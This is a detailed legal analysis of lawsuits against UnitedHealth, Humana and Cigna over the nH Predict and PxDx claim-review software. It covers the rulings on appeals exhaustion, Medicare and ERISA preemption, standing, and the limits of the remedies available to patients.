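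Elkins heard the motion on September 1, 2026, and allowed UnitedHealth to add the filed-rate defence. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) notes that no written order would follow. Elkins's ruling left open whether the doctrine applies to the patients' damages. Three days later the company filed its new answer, which lists the doctrine as its 23rd defence. If the defence succeeds, the patients can still seek compensation for the denied care itself, which they have pleaded as an alternative, but they would have to persuade the court that a class action can handle thousands of different medical histories.

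The schedule has already slipped. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the patients until December 31, 2026 to ask for class certification and UnitedHealth until March 4, 2027 to oppose it, with the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. As of August, neither side had taken a deposition. At the September hearing, Elkins gave the patients another month for their expert evidence and told both sides to propose new dates for the rest of the schedule. William Hull, a plaintiff, died in February 2026, and the *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* (2026) asked the court to let his executors take his place. Estates now represent Carol Clemens and Frank Chester Perry, who were both suing in their own names in April 2024.

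## Humana and the same software: suing over the premium instead of the denial

Humana also used nH Predict, although the program's developer, naviHealth, is part of its competitor UnitedHealth's Optum division, as Fierce Healthcare noted when Humana's members sued. UnitedHealth and Humana are the two largest Medicare Advantage insurers. The members filed in federal court in Kentucky in December 2023, a month after the UnitedHealth patients sued in Minnesota, and some of the same lawyers now work on both cases.

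The two lawsuits are close to a controlled comparison. Both involve the same software and elderly plaintiffs whose insurer stopped or refused to cover their recovery, and both insurers argued that the plaintiffs had not finished their appeals and that federal law preempted their claims. The main difference is the judge. The Humana judge was Rebecca Grady Jennings, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge's Go-Ahead* (2025). In August 2025 she let four of eight claims proceed, six months after Judge Tunheim let two of seven proceed against UnitedHealth. The comparison is imperfect because Humana's plan documents use different wording and Kentucky is in the Sixth Circuit, whose appeals court has been strict about Medicare appeals.

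### Why a buyer need not prove that a denial was wrong

Most of Judge Jennings's ruling in *Estate of Joanne Barrows v. Humana, Inc.* (W.D. Ky. 2025) depends on the difference between suing over denied care and suing over the premium. A member who wants Humana to pay for three more weeks in a nursing facility has to show that she needed them. If she claims instead that she paid for review by medical professionals and software did the review, she has to show only what Humana promised and what it did.

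Both sides agreed that the members had to finish the appeals only if their claims were "inextricably intertwined" with a claim for Medicare benefits, the test from *Heckler v. Ringer*. For each claim, Jennings asked whether the members could prove it without showing that Humana had wrongly refused to pay for anyone's care.

A breach of contract claim in Kentucky requires a contract, a breach and resulting damage. The members said Humana broke the contract by letting nH Predict make coverage decisions and by not telling them. They had asked for damages in an amount "to be proven at trial", which Jennings took to mean premiums paid for a service that Humana never delivered. She pointed out that the members were suing on behalf of everyone who had bought a Humana Medicare Advantage plan, including people who had never asked for care.

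Jennings applied the same reasoning to the members' claims for breach of the duty of good faith, unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping money) and fraud. In the fraud claim, the members said they would have paid less or bought another plan had they known about the software. She also let them seek an order requiring medical professionals to assess insurance claims individually, because it would not dictate the result of any claim. She ruled differently on a claim under North Carolina's unfair competition statute, which alleged that Humana's process was "designed to prematurely refuse coverage". She thought the members could not prove that without examining the denials.

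Tunheim had used the same test and reached the opposite result, because he thought the patients' real grievance was that UnitedHealth would not cover them. The Humana members' filing supports either reading. On the second page of the *Plaintiffs' First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), they state that they challenge Humana's process and not any individual denial. They then spend 12 pages on individual denials. Jennings took the members at their word about what they want, which is normal on a motion to dismiss, but her approach also lets a careful lawyer avoid the appeals by choosing a different measure of damages. Under her ruling, the appeals requirement still applies to any part of the case in which the members seek damages that require proof that a benefit decision was wrong.

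### The eight claims

Jennings then turned to preemption. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the members had argued, like the UnitedHealth patients, that the Medicare Act's preemption clause does not apply to judge-made law. Humana argued that the clause displaces every judge-made claim. Jennings accepted neither position, so she again went through the claims individually. The members had already conceded three of them at a hearing in April 2025.

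| Claim against Humana | Tied to a benefit decision? | Result | In the UnitedHealth case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | No | Goes forward | Goes forward |
| Implied duty of good faith | No | Goes forward | Goes forward |
| Unjust enrichment | No | Goes forward | Dismissed |
| Fraud by omission | No | Goes forward | Not brought |
| Unfair competition, North Carolina | Yes | Dismissed, preempted | Similar California claim dismissed |
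| Unfair claims settlement, North Carolina | Not decided | Dismissed, conceded | Similar Oregon claim dismissed |
| Insurance bad faith | Not decided | Dismissed, conceded | Dismissed |
| Unfair insurance practices, Minnesota | Not decided | Dismissed, conceded | Dismissed |

On the two contract claims, Jennings adopted Tunheim's reasoning that a court need only compare the insurer's conduct with its own documents. UnitedHealth's documents said that clinical staff and physicians make the decisions. The Humana passage that the members quoted says only that the company "works with your doctors and other providers" toward appropriate care, which an insurer could plausibly do while also using a prediction. A second passage, promising a written explanation of every denial, may help the members more, because they say Humana's letters gave invented medical reasons when the real reason was nH Predict's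 output. By September 2025 they were also telling the court that Humana's contracts require physicians to make decisions about medical necessity, which would make their case much stronger if the contracts say so plainly.

The unjust enrichment claims show how much the wording of a complaint can matter. The UnitedHealth patients said the insurer took their money intending to deny payments it owed, so Tunheim would have had to decide what it owed, which is a matter of federal law. The Humana members said they paid premiums for a kind of review they did not get, and Jennings saw no need to decide what care anyone was owed. One sentence of her opinion calls the claim preempted, but that must be a slip, because the analysis just before it and the order at the end let the claim proceed, and a month later Humana joined the members in listing it among the surviving claims.

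The fraud ruling looks the most vulnerable. Jennings relied partly on *Hofler v. Aetna* (2002), a Ninth Circuit decision that Medicare "does not completely preempt" state tort claims. But the *Hofler* court was deciding whether such claims count as federal ones, which affects where a case belongs, and it ruled a year before Congress widened the preemption clause. Humana also argued that fraud by omission requires a duty to disclose, and that Medicare's list of required disclosures to members does not include the technology a plan uses to review claims. The technology's absence from that list could help either side. It suggests that Humana had no federal duty to mention nH Predict, but also that there is no federal standard on that exact subject for the state claim to conflict with.

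### Sharon Merkley's seven denials

Because Jennings had found one claim tied to benefits, she also had to decide whether to excuse the unfinished appeals. The best-known allegation in the case concerns Sharon Merkley, a Kentucky woman with Parkinson's disease who entered a nursing facility in November 2023 after treatment for an autoimmune skin disease. The members' lawyers said she received seven denials in 30 days, "each after a successful appeal", and Jennings repeated that description.

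The dates in the complaint support most of this account. Humana issued Merkley's first denial on December 6 and her seventh on January 5, and each new denial came two to eight days after the one before. An independent reviewer overturned the first six, but she lost her appeal of the seventh and a second-level appeal. After another hospital stay she received five more denials, and the reviewer overturned four of them. In all, the reviewer overturned 10 of 12 denials in a little over three months.

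An insurer may reassess a patient who is recovering, so a new denial after a successful appeal is not improper in itself. But Merkley's third denial came one day after the second successful appeal, which makes it harder to believe that much had changed. Humana says that successful appeals by two of the named plaintiffs show that the process works, though each of Merkley's wins gave only a few days before another deadline.

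Jennings took these allegations as true and, like Tunheim, found futility and irreparable harm. Unlike him, she also found the members' claims collateral to benefits, because she read them as claims over premiums.

### "No review at all"

The Sixth Circuit has described a much narrower exception. In a 2013 case brought by a rehabilitation provider, it wrote that courts may excuse unfinished Medicare appeals only where requiring them "would mean no review at all". The phrase comes from *Shalala v. Illinois Council on Long Term Care* (2000), in which the Supreme Court required a nursing home association to bring its challenge to Medicare's rules through the agency first. Under that decision, delay and expense do not excuse a party from the appeals process. The agency's inability to decide a particular question does not either, because a court can decide it when reviewing the agency's final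 decision.

Jennings quoted the narrow test but applied only the three ordinary factors. In her discussion of preemption, she wrote that federal officials would never review Humana's conduct because no member would ever complete the appeals. If that were true, the members would meet even the narrow test.

The members' argument that the appeals are endless does not fit their own complaint very well. They allege that Humana pays the claims that reach an administrative law judge, so that none gets to the Medicare Appeals Council. But Dolly Balani, one of the members, lost before an administrative law judge in February 2024, three months after the first denial, and appealed to the Council. A person who loses there can sue, so her appeals were slow and perhaps unfair but not endless. The ruling doesn't mention her appeal. On these facts the members probably fail the Sixth Circuit's version of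 the test.

They could answer that the test addresses a different question. In *Illinois Council*, the Court used the phrase to interpret *Bowen v. Michigan Academy of Family Physicians* (1986), which concerns when the ban on bypassing the agency applies in the first place. The three-factor waiver comes from *Bowen v. City of New York*, also decided in 1986, which concerns excusing people who have already submitted claims. Humana's *Defendant's Post-Argument Supplemental Brief in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) nevertheless counts five decisions in thirty years in which the Sixth Circuit required the Medicare appeals and refused a waiver. One of them, *Giesse* (2008), ended a Medicare Advantage member's contract and fraud claims, and Jennings did not discuss it.

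The waiver did not change which claims survived, because preemption removed the North Carolina claim anyway. It would matter if the Sixth Circuit decided that the premium claims are really about benefits, or if the members asked for the cost of the care Humana refused.

### The rulings that would stop the case

Humana's preemption arguments have done better elsewhere. Humana itself won the oldest of the main cases, *Do Sung Uhm v. Humana* (2010). The Uhms paid premiums for a Medicare drug plan and said that Humana did not provide the coverage, so they bought their medicine themselves. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, treated their contract and unjust enrichment claims as claims for benefits, which they should have appealed. Their fraud and consumer protection claims needed no appeal, but federal law preempted them, because a court would have had to decide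 whether marketing materials reviewed by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, were misleading.

The *Barrows* members also say that they paid premiums and did not get what they paid for, so the similarity to *Uhm* is a problem for them. A judge following *Uhm* would almost certainly dismiss their fraud claim. The contract, good faith and unjust enrichment claims would depend on whether physician review is part of the benefit or a separate promise about how Humana handles claims. Jennings described *Uhm* as holding that federal standards preempt state laws "inconsistent with" them, and found *Lokken*, the UnitedHealth case, more persuasive because its facts were the same.

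*Haaland v. Presbyterian Health Plan* (2018), a federal trial court decision from New Mexico, involved a Medicare Advantage patient named Billie Joe Hall. According to Midpage, a legal research service, her doctor asked the plan in August 2014 to approve an evaluation for a liver transplant. The plan refused, saying that her disease was not severe enough. She did not appeal, and she died of liver disease that December. Her heirs sued for negligence and age discrimination, but the court held that they had needed to appeal and that federal law preempted their claims in any case. The result was the same whether the plan had misapplied the medical necessity standard or ignored it, and even though the heirs wanted damages for a death instead of payment for treatment.

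This reasoning would threaten all four surviving claims against Humana. Alleging that software replaced individual review amounts to alleging that Humana ignored the federal standard for medical necessity, and under *Haaland* that is a federal matter however the plaintiff labels it. The members' best reply is that, unlike Hall's heirs, they do not need to prove that a denial was wrong. Jennings cited *Haaland* as an example of preemption but did not explain why the two cases came out differently.

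The newest ruling, the Ninth Circuit's *Estate of Bibi Ahmad v. UnitedHealth Group Incorporated* (2026), came in July, 11 months after hers. The lawsuit accused UnitedHealth of marketing that led older people to give up original Medicare without realizing it (Hilton, 2026, *Appeals court tosses lawsuit accusing UnitedHealth of misleading seniors*). It relied on California's consumer protection statutes. The judges held that federal law preempts these claims because CMS already regulates how plans advertise and communicate, even if the state rule only repeats or supports the federal one. They also rejected the estate's argument that it could avoid preemption because the defendants were not themselves Medicare Advantage plans.

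*Ahmad* would end the fraud claim against Humana, which concerns what the company told buyers. Its effect on the contract claims is less certain, because the estate in *Ahmad* brought none and the court had no reason to consider a promise in a plan document. Humana argues that CMS also reviews those documents and can punish a plan that misleads its members. Jennings answered that no member would finish the appeals, so CMS would never review Humana's actions. This seems to me the weakest part of her opinion, because CMS checks plan documents and receives complaints about plans whether or not anybody appeals. Still, the Ninth Circuit marked *Ahmad* as not for publication, so it is not binding precedent even there, and a Kentucky judge can disregard it.

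Tunheim and Jennings asked whether the state claim regulates the same subject as a federal standard, and the Ninth Circuit asks nearly the same question, but the courts disagree about what the subject is. If it is whether an insurer kept its word, ordinary contract law governs it, but if it is how a Medicare plan decides claims and describes itself to members, federal rules already cover it. Horvitz & Levy's *State-law tort and statutory claims against health insurer are expressly preempted* (2026) describes a case in which California's Supreme Court also found preemption, after a man developed untreated pressure sores in a nursing facility and his son sued the father's Medicare Advantage insurer.

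The Supreme Court has treated promises differently under another broad preemption clause. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), it let passengers sue over an airline's frequent-flyer promises but not under a state consumer fraud law. The same division would allow the contract claim against Humana and bar the fraud claim. Unjust enrichment would be harder to classify, since a court imposes that duty instead of enforcing one the insurer accepted.

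### What the premium theory gives up

Lorraine Kohl, another plaintiff, paid Humana $224 a month. She broke a hip in December 2022 and the other the next month. Humana paid for some of her nursing care and then stopped, leaving her with a bill of $22,806.70. If a jury decided that a plan with software review was worth $200 a month, Kohl's loss would be $24 a month, or $288 a year. A neighbor who bought the same plan and never saw a doctor would have the same loss. Kohl's unpaid bill is about 79 times that yearly amount. Merkley's premium was $46 a month, so it would take about 45 years of fully refunded premiums to cover the $25,000 she had paid or owed for nursing care by April 2024.

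The premium theory works best for people the software never harmed. It provides no compensation for a fall at home, a worse infection or a death, and the court doesn't have to decide whether Humana should have covered Kohl's care. As in the UnitedHealth case, the court may never consider whether nH Predict's estimates were accurate.

A suit over premiums can combine small losses across many members. The members put Humana's Medicare Advantage enrollment at 5.1 million. If half of them paid a premium and each overpaid by $5 a month, the total would be $153 million a year, enough to make an insurer reconsider its methods. An order requiring individual review might help future patients more than the money would, but it would tell a Medicare plan how to decide claims, which looks very much like something federal rules already govern. Jennings did not separately consider whether preemption would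 block such an order.

Pricing the difference between the plan Humana represented and the one members received will be difficult, and the members may face the filed-rate defence that UnitedHealth has raised against the same kind of overpayment claim. Humana also objects in the *Rule 26(f) Joint Status Report and Proposed Discovery Plan* (Abate, Boelter and colleagues, 2025) that the proposed class probably includes millions of people, among them at least one named plaintiff, for whom nobody used nH Predict. That may not matter if the injury is buying a plan worth less than Humana represented, but it matters a great deal if the injury is having software decide a claim, because the court would then have to look at records one person at a time.

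Humana also denies using nH Predict to make adverse coverage decisions and says that physicians made every denial individually under Medicare's criteria.

### The case in late 2026

No judge or jury has tested that denial. By July 2026, Humana had produced documents in 14 batches and three former naviHealth employees had produced some of their own, according to the *Joint Status Report* (Morbey, Lehman and colleagues, 2026). Humana planned to question the plaintiffs and some of their relatives under oath after the plaintiffs asked for class certification.

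The Western District of Kentucky's scheduling order in *Estate of Joanne Barrows v. Humana Inc* (2026) gave the members more time for that request, moving the deadline from June 25 to October 15, 2026. It also set a December 10 deadline for discovery on the named plaintiffs and the class. Humana's response is due on January 13, 2027, and the members' reply on April 13. The members agreed to let Humana add another defence, which the order does not identify. The court has not set a trial date, and the two sides will propose a schedule for the rest of the case only after it rules on the class. Humana has kept its exhaustion and preemption arguments for appeal, so the Sixth Circuit may still decide whether the members could sue.

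## Cigna's PxDx: proving that the software handled your claim

The judges in the two nH Predict cases assumed for the time being that software had decided the patients' claims, but members of health plans run by Cigna, another large insurer, had to prove it almost immediately. They sued in federal court in California in July 2023 over a program called PxDx. Cigna responded with sworn evidence that the program had never handled the claims of three of the six people then suing. Discovery had not started and the three had no evidence to rebut Cigna's, so they lost two of their three legal claims.

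### How PxDx sorts claims

PxDx is short for "procedure to diagnosis". A medical bill carries one code for the service and another for the patient's condition, and the program checks whether Cigna accepts that pair. If a doctor orders a vitamin D test for a patient with a bone disease, for example, the pair might be on Cigna's list, and Cigna pays. If the diagnosis is tiredness, the pair might not be on the list, and the claim goes into a batch of denials that a Cigna doctor signs.

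ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, described the system on March 25, 2023, and Clarkson Law Firm's *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) takes its central figures from that article. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or 100 hours in total. At ten minutes a file, they would have needed 50,000 hours, or about 150 doctors working full time for the two months.

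The average probably measures only the time doctors spent signing denials. A doctor who signs a batch of 500 in ten minutes averages 1.2 seconds on each, even if nobody looked at any of them individually. The average also leaves out the time Cigna's staff spent deciding which pairs of procedures and diagnoses to accept, which presumably took most of the medical judgment.

Cigna says that only a small subset of services go through PxDx. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials* quotes the company describing PxDx as a simple process that speeds up payment for common, fairly cheap tests and treatments and is "not powered by AI or an algorithm". In its motion to dismiss, Cigna (2024) relied on Dr. Alan Muney, its former chief medical officer, who helped develop PxDx. He had told ProPublica that PxDx let the company "cheaply identify claims that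 it had a right to deny", and that his team had built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare. Cigna also compares PxDx to Medicare's reviews, and the comparison has some merit because Medicare's contractors publish lists of the diagnoses for which they will pay for a vitamin D test.

PxDx is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word, because a computer applies a fixed list to every claim, though it is easier to accept that it is not AI. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again rejected the word "algorithm" but admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. The label made no difference in court, where Judge Dale Drozd called PxDx an algorithm throughout his ruling and asked who had made the decisions.

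### Six people and three claims

All six plaintiffs had health coverage through an employer, so ERISA, the federal law on employer benefit plans, governed their dispute. Their first three complaints relied on state law. Cigna argued that ERISA preempted those claims, and the plaintiffs replaced all but one.

That left three claims. One, for benefits, asked Cigna to pay what the plans owed. Another alleged a breach of fiduciary duty, the obligation of whoever runs a plan to follow its terms and act in its members' interest. The last relied on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people sue over business practices that break other laws. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), which Drozd signed on March 30, 2025, had these results:

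| Plaintiff and treatment | PxDx letter? | Benefits | Fiduciary duty | California law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzanne Kisting-Leung, two ultrasounds | No | Dismissed, no plan term | Dismissed, no standing | Dismissed, no standing |
| Cristina Thornhill, genetic test after finding a mole | No | Dismissed, no plan term | Dismissed, no standing | Dismissed, no standing |
| Amanda Bredlow, fertility treatment | No | Dismissed, no plan term | Dismissed, no standing | Not brought |
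| Randall Rentsch, spinal injections | Yes, 2016 | Dismissed, too late and no plan term | Goes forward | Dismissed, too late |
| Samantha Dababneh, vitamin D test | Yes | Dismissed, no plan term | Goes forward | Goes forward |
| Abdulhussein Abbas, monitoring around back surgery and an injection | Yes, 2023 | Dismissed, no plan term | Goes forward | Not brought |

The complaint brought the California claim only for the four Californians, but Drozd's order also dismisses a California claim by Bredlow, who lives in Washington State and had not made one.

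### No letter, no standing

Cigna's evidence came from Dr. Julie Kessel, one of its medical officers, who swore that when Cigna denies a claim through PxDx, it sends the patient and the provider a separate letter naming the services, the diagnosis codes and the coverage policy it applied. She found no such letter for Kisting-Leung, Thornhill or Bredlow. Cigna's records listed other reasons for the denials: Kisting-Leung's plan did not cover the service, Thornhill's medical records never arrived, and the code on Bredlow's claim was missing or invalid, as she acknowledged in her complaint.

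Because this was a factual challenge to standing, Drozd could look beyond the complaint. But under *Bowen v. Energizer*, a 2024 Ninth Circuit decision, a judge must leave a disputed fact for trial if standing and the merits both depend on it. Both depend on whether PxDx handled a claim, so Drozd used the summary judgment test, which asks whether the evidence leaves a real dispute for trial. That test normally protects plaintiffs from losing on the facts too early, but it did not help these three because they offered no evidence. They objected only that Kessel had used words like "typically" about the codes Cigna uses to state its reason for a denial.

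They also argued that a wrongly denied claim is an injury however the insurer reached the denial. Drozd agreed for the benefits claim, so all six had standing to bring it. But a plaintiff needs standing for each claim, as the Supreme Court stressed in its 2021 *TransUnion* ruling, and the other two claims challenged the use of PxDx. Drozd reasoned that a denial PxDx had not produced was not "fairly traceable" to PxDx. Cigna had argued only that the three had no injury. Drozd raised traceability himself, as federal judges must when they doubt their jurisdiction.

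The inference from the missing letters is the weak point because it holds only if Cigna always sends one, and the plaintiffs' theory was that Cigna routinely hides the program's role. Only Cigna could search its files, and nobody had yet questioned Kessel under oath. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that other insurers have also denied using an algorithm on a plaintiff's claims, and that disproving such a denial can be difficult. UnitedHealth could have tried the same approach over nH Predict but challenged only the wording of the complaint, which is partly why the patients suing it reached discovery.

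Still, the plaintiffs' lawyers had warning in 2023, when Ayesha Smiley, one of the two original plaintiffs, left the suit. Cigna was already telling reporters that its research showed the claims in the complaint had not gone through PxDx, Hilton reported in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*. Courts can allow limited discovery on standing, but Drozd's order mentions no request for it. Federal regulations also entitle members who appeal a denial to free copies of the documents relevant to their claims, and Kisting-Leung, Thornhill and Bredlow had all appealed.

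Kisting-Leung and Bredlow also used the theory that worked for Humana's members. They said they would have paid less for their coverage, or refused it, had they known about PxDx. Cigna replied that a member whose claims never went through PxDx received the coverage she expected. Drozd assumed that standing depended on PxDx review and did not discuss the argument about premiums.

### A letter that came too early

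Rentsch had the opposite problem because his complaint described a 2016 denial letter indicating that PxDx had reviewed his claim, although he alleged that he learned about PxDx from ProPublica's article in 2023. Drozd had to apply three time limits to his case.

The plan required members to sue for benefits within three years of submitting a claim. In *Heimeshoff v. Hartford* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a plan may set a reasonable limit of this kind, even one that starts before the member can sue. Cigna dated Rentsch's last denial to February 2018, more than five years before the lawsuit. A court can extend the time if extraordinary circumstances prevented a diligent person from suing, but Drozd found that overlooking a letter did not qualify.

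California's unfair competition law allows four years to sue. Courts can start that period later, when a reasonable person would have discovered the facts, but that argument failed too because of the 2016 letter.

The letter that ended two of Rentsch's claims did not end the third, the fiduciary claim. ERISA has its own time limit for fiduciary claims, and Drozd held that it overrides the plan's, although courts disagree about this. A member has six years from the breach or three years from gaining "actual knowledge" of it, whichever ends first. In *Intel v. Sulyma* (2020), the Supreme Court read "actual knowledge" literally, so receiving a document does not give a person that knowledge if they never took in its contents.

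Even Rentsch's claim may be too late. Drozd discussed the three-year limit but not the six-year one. Cigna has since denied sending the June 2016 letter that he relied on. It admits sending one in October 2016, after PxDx reviewed a set of laboratory tests, but denies sending the later letters Rentsch describes about his injections. If the October 2016 denial was the only one PxDx produced, the six-year limit expired in October 2022, nine months before the lawsuit. Rentsch would then need ERISA's exception for fraud or concealment, and Cigna would cite the letter again.

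A member thus needs some proof that PxDx handled her claim, and she has to act on it quickly. Only Dababneh and Abbas, whose denials came in 2022 or later, met both conditions.

### Benefit claims without a plan term or an appeal

Cigna defeated all six plaintiffs' claims for benefits. A member who sues for benefits under ERISA must identify the plan term that entitles her to them, because the court can enforce only the plan. Kisting-Leung came closest by quoting a Cigna coverage policy under which an ultrasound like hers is medically necessary when a doctor suspects pelvic disease. Drozd ruled that the policy is a set of guidelines Cigna uses to judge claims and is separate from the plan. The other plaintiffs relied on a promise to pay for "covered health services", which he thought too general.

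This looks like a drafting error that the plaintiffs could have fixed. Cigna had attached the plans to its motion, and Drozd gave them 21 days to amend. Hilton's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* described what the ruling left them as a narrow opening. The plaintiffs did not file a new complaint, and in May 2025 Cigna answered the existing one. They may have preferred to drop a claim that would have required proving, patient by patient, that each test was necessary. Nobody in the lawsuit is now asking a judge to decide whether a plan covered a particular treatment.

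The plaintiffs might also have benefited from a court order requiring Cigna to process their claims again. In *Wit v. United Behavioral Health* (2023), the Ninth Circuit said that a member can ask for such an order if the insurer used the wrong standard and she might have won under the right one. That remedy is part of the benefits claim, and Drozd noted that the plaintiffs had not asked for it.

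Cigna also pointed out that Dababneh and Rentsch had never alleged that they appealed their denials within the plan, but the judge did not need to rule on that argument. The Medicare Act spells out its appeals requirement, while ERISA requires only that plans offer an appeal. Judges added the rule that members must use it before suing for benefits. Courts generally make exceptions when an appeal would be futile, when it could not provide an adequate remedy, or when the plan has not followed ERISA's rules on handling claims.

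The plaintiffs argued that appealing was futile because Cigna had hidden the real reason for its denials. Cigna answered that the plaintiffs knew it had judged the treatment medically unnecessary, and that their doctors could have contested this without knowing how the company reached its view. Cigna seems right on this point, because a doctor can explain why Dababneh needed a vitamin D test without understanding the program that rejected it. An appeal might well have got the test paid for.

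An insurer that relies on this rule may have to prove that no appeals were made. Bloomberg Tax's *Cigna Ordered to Face Trial Over $6 Million in Covid Test Costs* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a Connecticut judge let medical providers take most of a $6 million dispute over Covid tests to trial. Cigna had argued that the providers did not appeal properly, but the judge held that it had to show there was no evidence of any appeals.

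### A medical director who "pushes the button"

The fiduciary claim rests on the plans' wording, under which determinations of medical necessity are made "by a Medical Director". Cigna argued that it had followed this wording, because the complaint itself describes doctors using PxDx to deny claims.

Many plans give the administrator discretion to interpret them, and a court then overturns the administrator's reading only for an abuse of discretion, such as a reading that conflicts with the plan's plain language. Drozd assumed this standard applied and still rejected Cigna's argument. He held that Cigna's reading conflicted with the plain language because it would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". In discussing California law, he added that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even be overseeing the algorithm.

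Drozd took ProPublica's figures as true, and Cigna can still contest them. Cigna also has a better argument than the one he rejected. It could say that its doctors made the decision in advance, when they settled which diagnoses justify a vitamin D test, and that the program merely applies that decision. For a cheap test with well-understood uses, a doctor reading each file might reach the same answer nearly every time. The members would reply that they were promised a decision on their own claim, and that a list of codes cannot account for whatever is unusual about a patient. Cigna's motion also cited a sentence in most of the plans under which procedures for determining medical necessity "vary, according to the type of service". Drozd did not address that sentence, and it may matter more at the next stage.

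Cigna also argued that ERISA's guarantee of a "full and fair review" applies only after a denial, when the member appeals, so the way it reached the first decision could not violate that guarantee. Drozd did not need to decide this because a breach of the plan's terms was enough. Cigna's other objection was that the fiduciary claim duplicated the benefits claim. Drozd held that the plaintiffs could pursue both because they asked for different remedies. A court order could change how Cigna handles future claims, which paying for one vitamin D test would not do.

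That order may be hard to get, because Cigna says in its answer that Dababneh, Rentsch and Abbas are former members of the plans it runs. If none of them can expect another Cigna denial, they may lack standing to seek changes to Cigna's practices. They have also asked for Cigna to give up money it gained through PxDx, but Drozd did not decide whether ERISA allows that here.

### California's rule that a doctor must decide

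Dababneh's remaining claim relies on a section of California's Health and Safety Code that lets only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, refuse to authorize care on grounds of medical necessity. Drozd found that the complaint described a violation because, as he had already reasoned, PxDx and not a doctor was making the decision.

He then had to decide whether ERISA preempted the claim. Normally it would, because a complaint about how an employer's plan processed claims clearly relates to the plan. But ERISA's savings clause exempts state laws that regulate insurance. To qualify, a law must be aimed at insurers and substantially affect how they and their customers share risk.

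Drozd found that the California rule met both conditions. Under the rule, Californians cannot buy cheaper insurance that lets software make these decisions. It also probably leads insurers to pay more claims, since the complaint alleged that PxDx saved Cigna money by denying claims it used to pay. The Medicare Act has no exception this broad, which is one reason the UnitedHealth and Humana patients lost their claims under state insurance statutes.

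The savings clause has a large exception. Many employers, especially big ones, pay their workers' medical bills from their own funds and hire an insurer only to administer the plan. ERISA provides that a state may not treat such a self-funded plan as an insurance company, and in *FMC Corp. v. Holliday* (1990) the Supreme Court held that state insurance laws therefore do not reach it. Suppose two neighbors in Sacramento both have Cigna cards and both receive PxDx denials for the same test. California's rule protects the one whose small employer bought a policy from Cigna, but not the one whose employer funds its own plan, and she may not know which type of plan she has. Most American workers with employer coverage are in self-funded plans, according to annual surveys by the health policy group KFF, and newer state laws on AI in claim review do not reach those plans either.

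Drozd did not ask which type of plan Dababneh had. According to Cigna's answer, her employer sponsored a plan that Cigna administered, and the complaint defines the class as members of plans for which Cigna is the claims administrator. If the employer paid the claims itself, the savings clause may not save her California claim after all.

### What ERISA does to an injury

The benefits claim lets a member recover what the plan owed her, and often her lawyers' fees. It does not compensate her for harm caused by the plan's refusal to pay. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses to approve a $2,000 scan and a tumor grows for eight months. The patient can get the $2,000 back if she paid for the scan herself, but if she could not afford it and went without, she has no bill for the court to reimburse.

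PxDx mostly deals with bills for treatment the patient has already had, so the usual harm is an unexpected debt, which ERISA can in principle remedy. ERISA falls much further short when a plan decides before treatment. The standard example is *Corcoran v. United HealthCare* (1992), a Fifth Circuit decision that predates PxDx. Florence Corcoran worked for South Central Bell, whose self-funded plan used United HealthCare to judge in advance whether a hospital stay was necessary. In 1989, when she was late in a high-risk pregnancy, her doctor wanted her in the hospital so that he could monitor the fetus around the clock. United instead approved up to ten hours a day of home nursing. On October 25, while no nurse was on duty, the fetus went into distress and died.

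Corcoran and her husband sued in Louisiana for wrongful death. The appeals court agreed that United had made a medical decision, but held that it did so while deciding what the plan would pay for, so ERISA preempted the state claim. The court also found that ERISA itself did not provide damages for emotional distress. The judges acknowledged that this left the couple with "no remedy, state or federal, for what may have been a serious mistake". The court had applied the law correctly, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

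Texas tried to close the gap in 1997 with a statute that made health plans liable for careless treatment decisions. Two patients sued under it, and their cases reached the Supreme Court together as *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004). Juan Davila had a severe reaction to a drug he took because Aetna would not pay for the one his doctor prescribed. Ruby Calad left the hospital after surgery when Cigna refused to cover a longer stay, and had to go back with complications. The Court unanimously ruled against both, holding that ERISA's remedies are the only ones if a person could have sued under ERISA for the benefit and the state claim does not depend on a separate legal duty. The justices noted that the patients could have paid for the care and sought reimbursement, or asked a judge for an emergency order. Either course is difficult for someone who has just had surgery. Justice Ginsburg joined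 the decision but urged Congress and the Court to reconsider "an unjust and increasingly tangled ERISA regime". Congress has not done so, and ERISA still displaces state claims, as in the Sixth Circuit's *Patterson v. UnitedHealth* (December 2025).

*Davila* could also defeat Dababneh's California claim. The Court said that ERISA preempts even a state law regulating insurance if the law gives people a way to claim benefits outside ERISA. Dababneh's claim survived partly because Cigna said in its last brief on the motion that it was not making this argument, so Drozd did not consider it.

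Some plaintiffs have tried to get compensation through the fiduciary claim instead. In *CIGNA v. Amara* (2011), the Supreme Court suggested that judges could order a fiduciary to pay for losses its breach had caused, since courts of equity once did so. Lower courts disagree about how broadly this applies. *Rose v. PSA Airlines* (2023) was brought by the mother of a man who died after his employer's plan refused to cover a heart transplant. The Fourth Circuit held that she could seek money the defendants had wrongly kept, but not compensation for the loss itself.

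### What employers get in return

Defenders of these rules start from the fact that ERISA did not require employers to offer health plans. In *Pilot Life v. Dedeaux* (1987), which barred a Mississippi worker's suit over an insurer's bad faith, the Supreme Court described ERISA's remedies as a balance between settling claims fairly and encouraging employers to set up plans. An employer with workers in thirty states can run one plan under one set of rules and predict its cost. If every denied claim could lead to a jury trial under state law, some employers would pay for more insurance, some would approve care that does no good, and some would offer less coverage.

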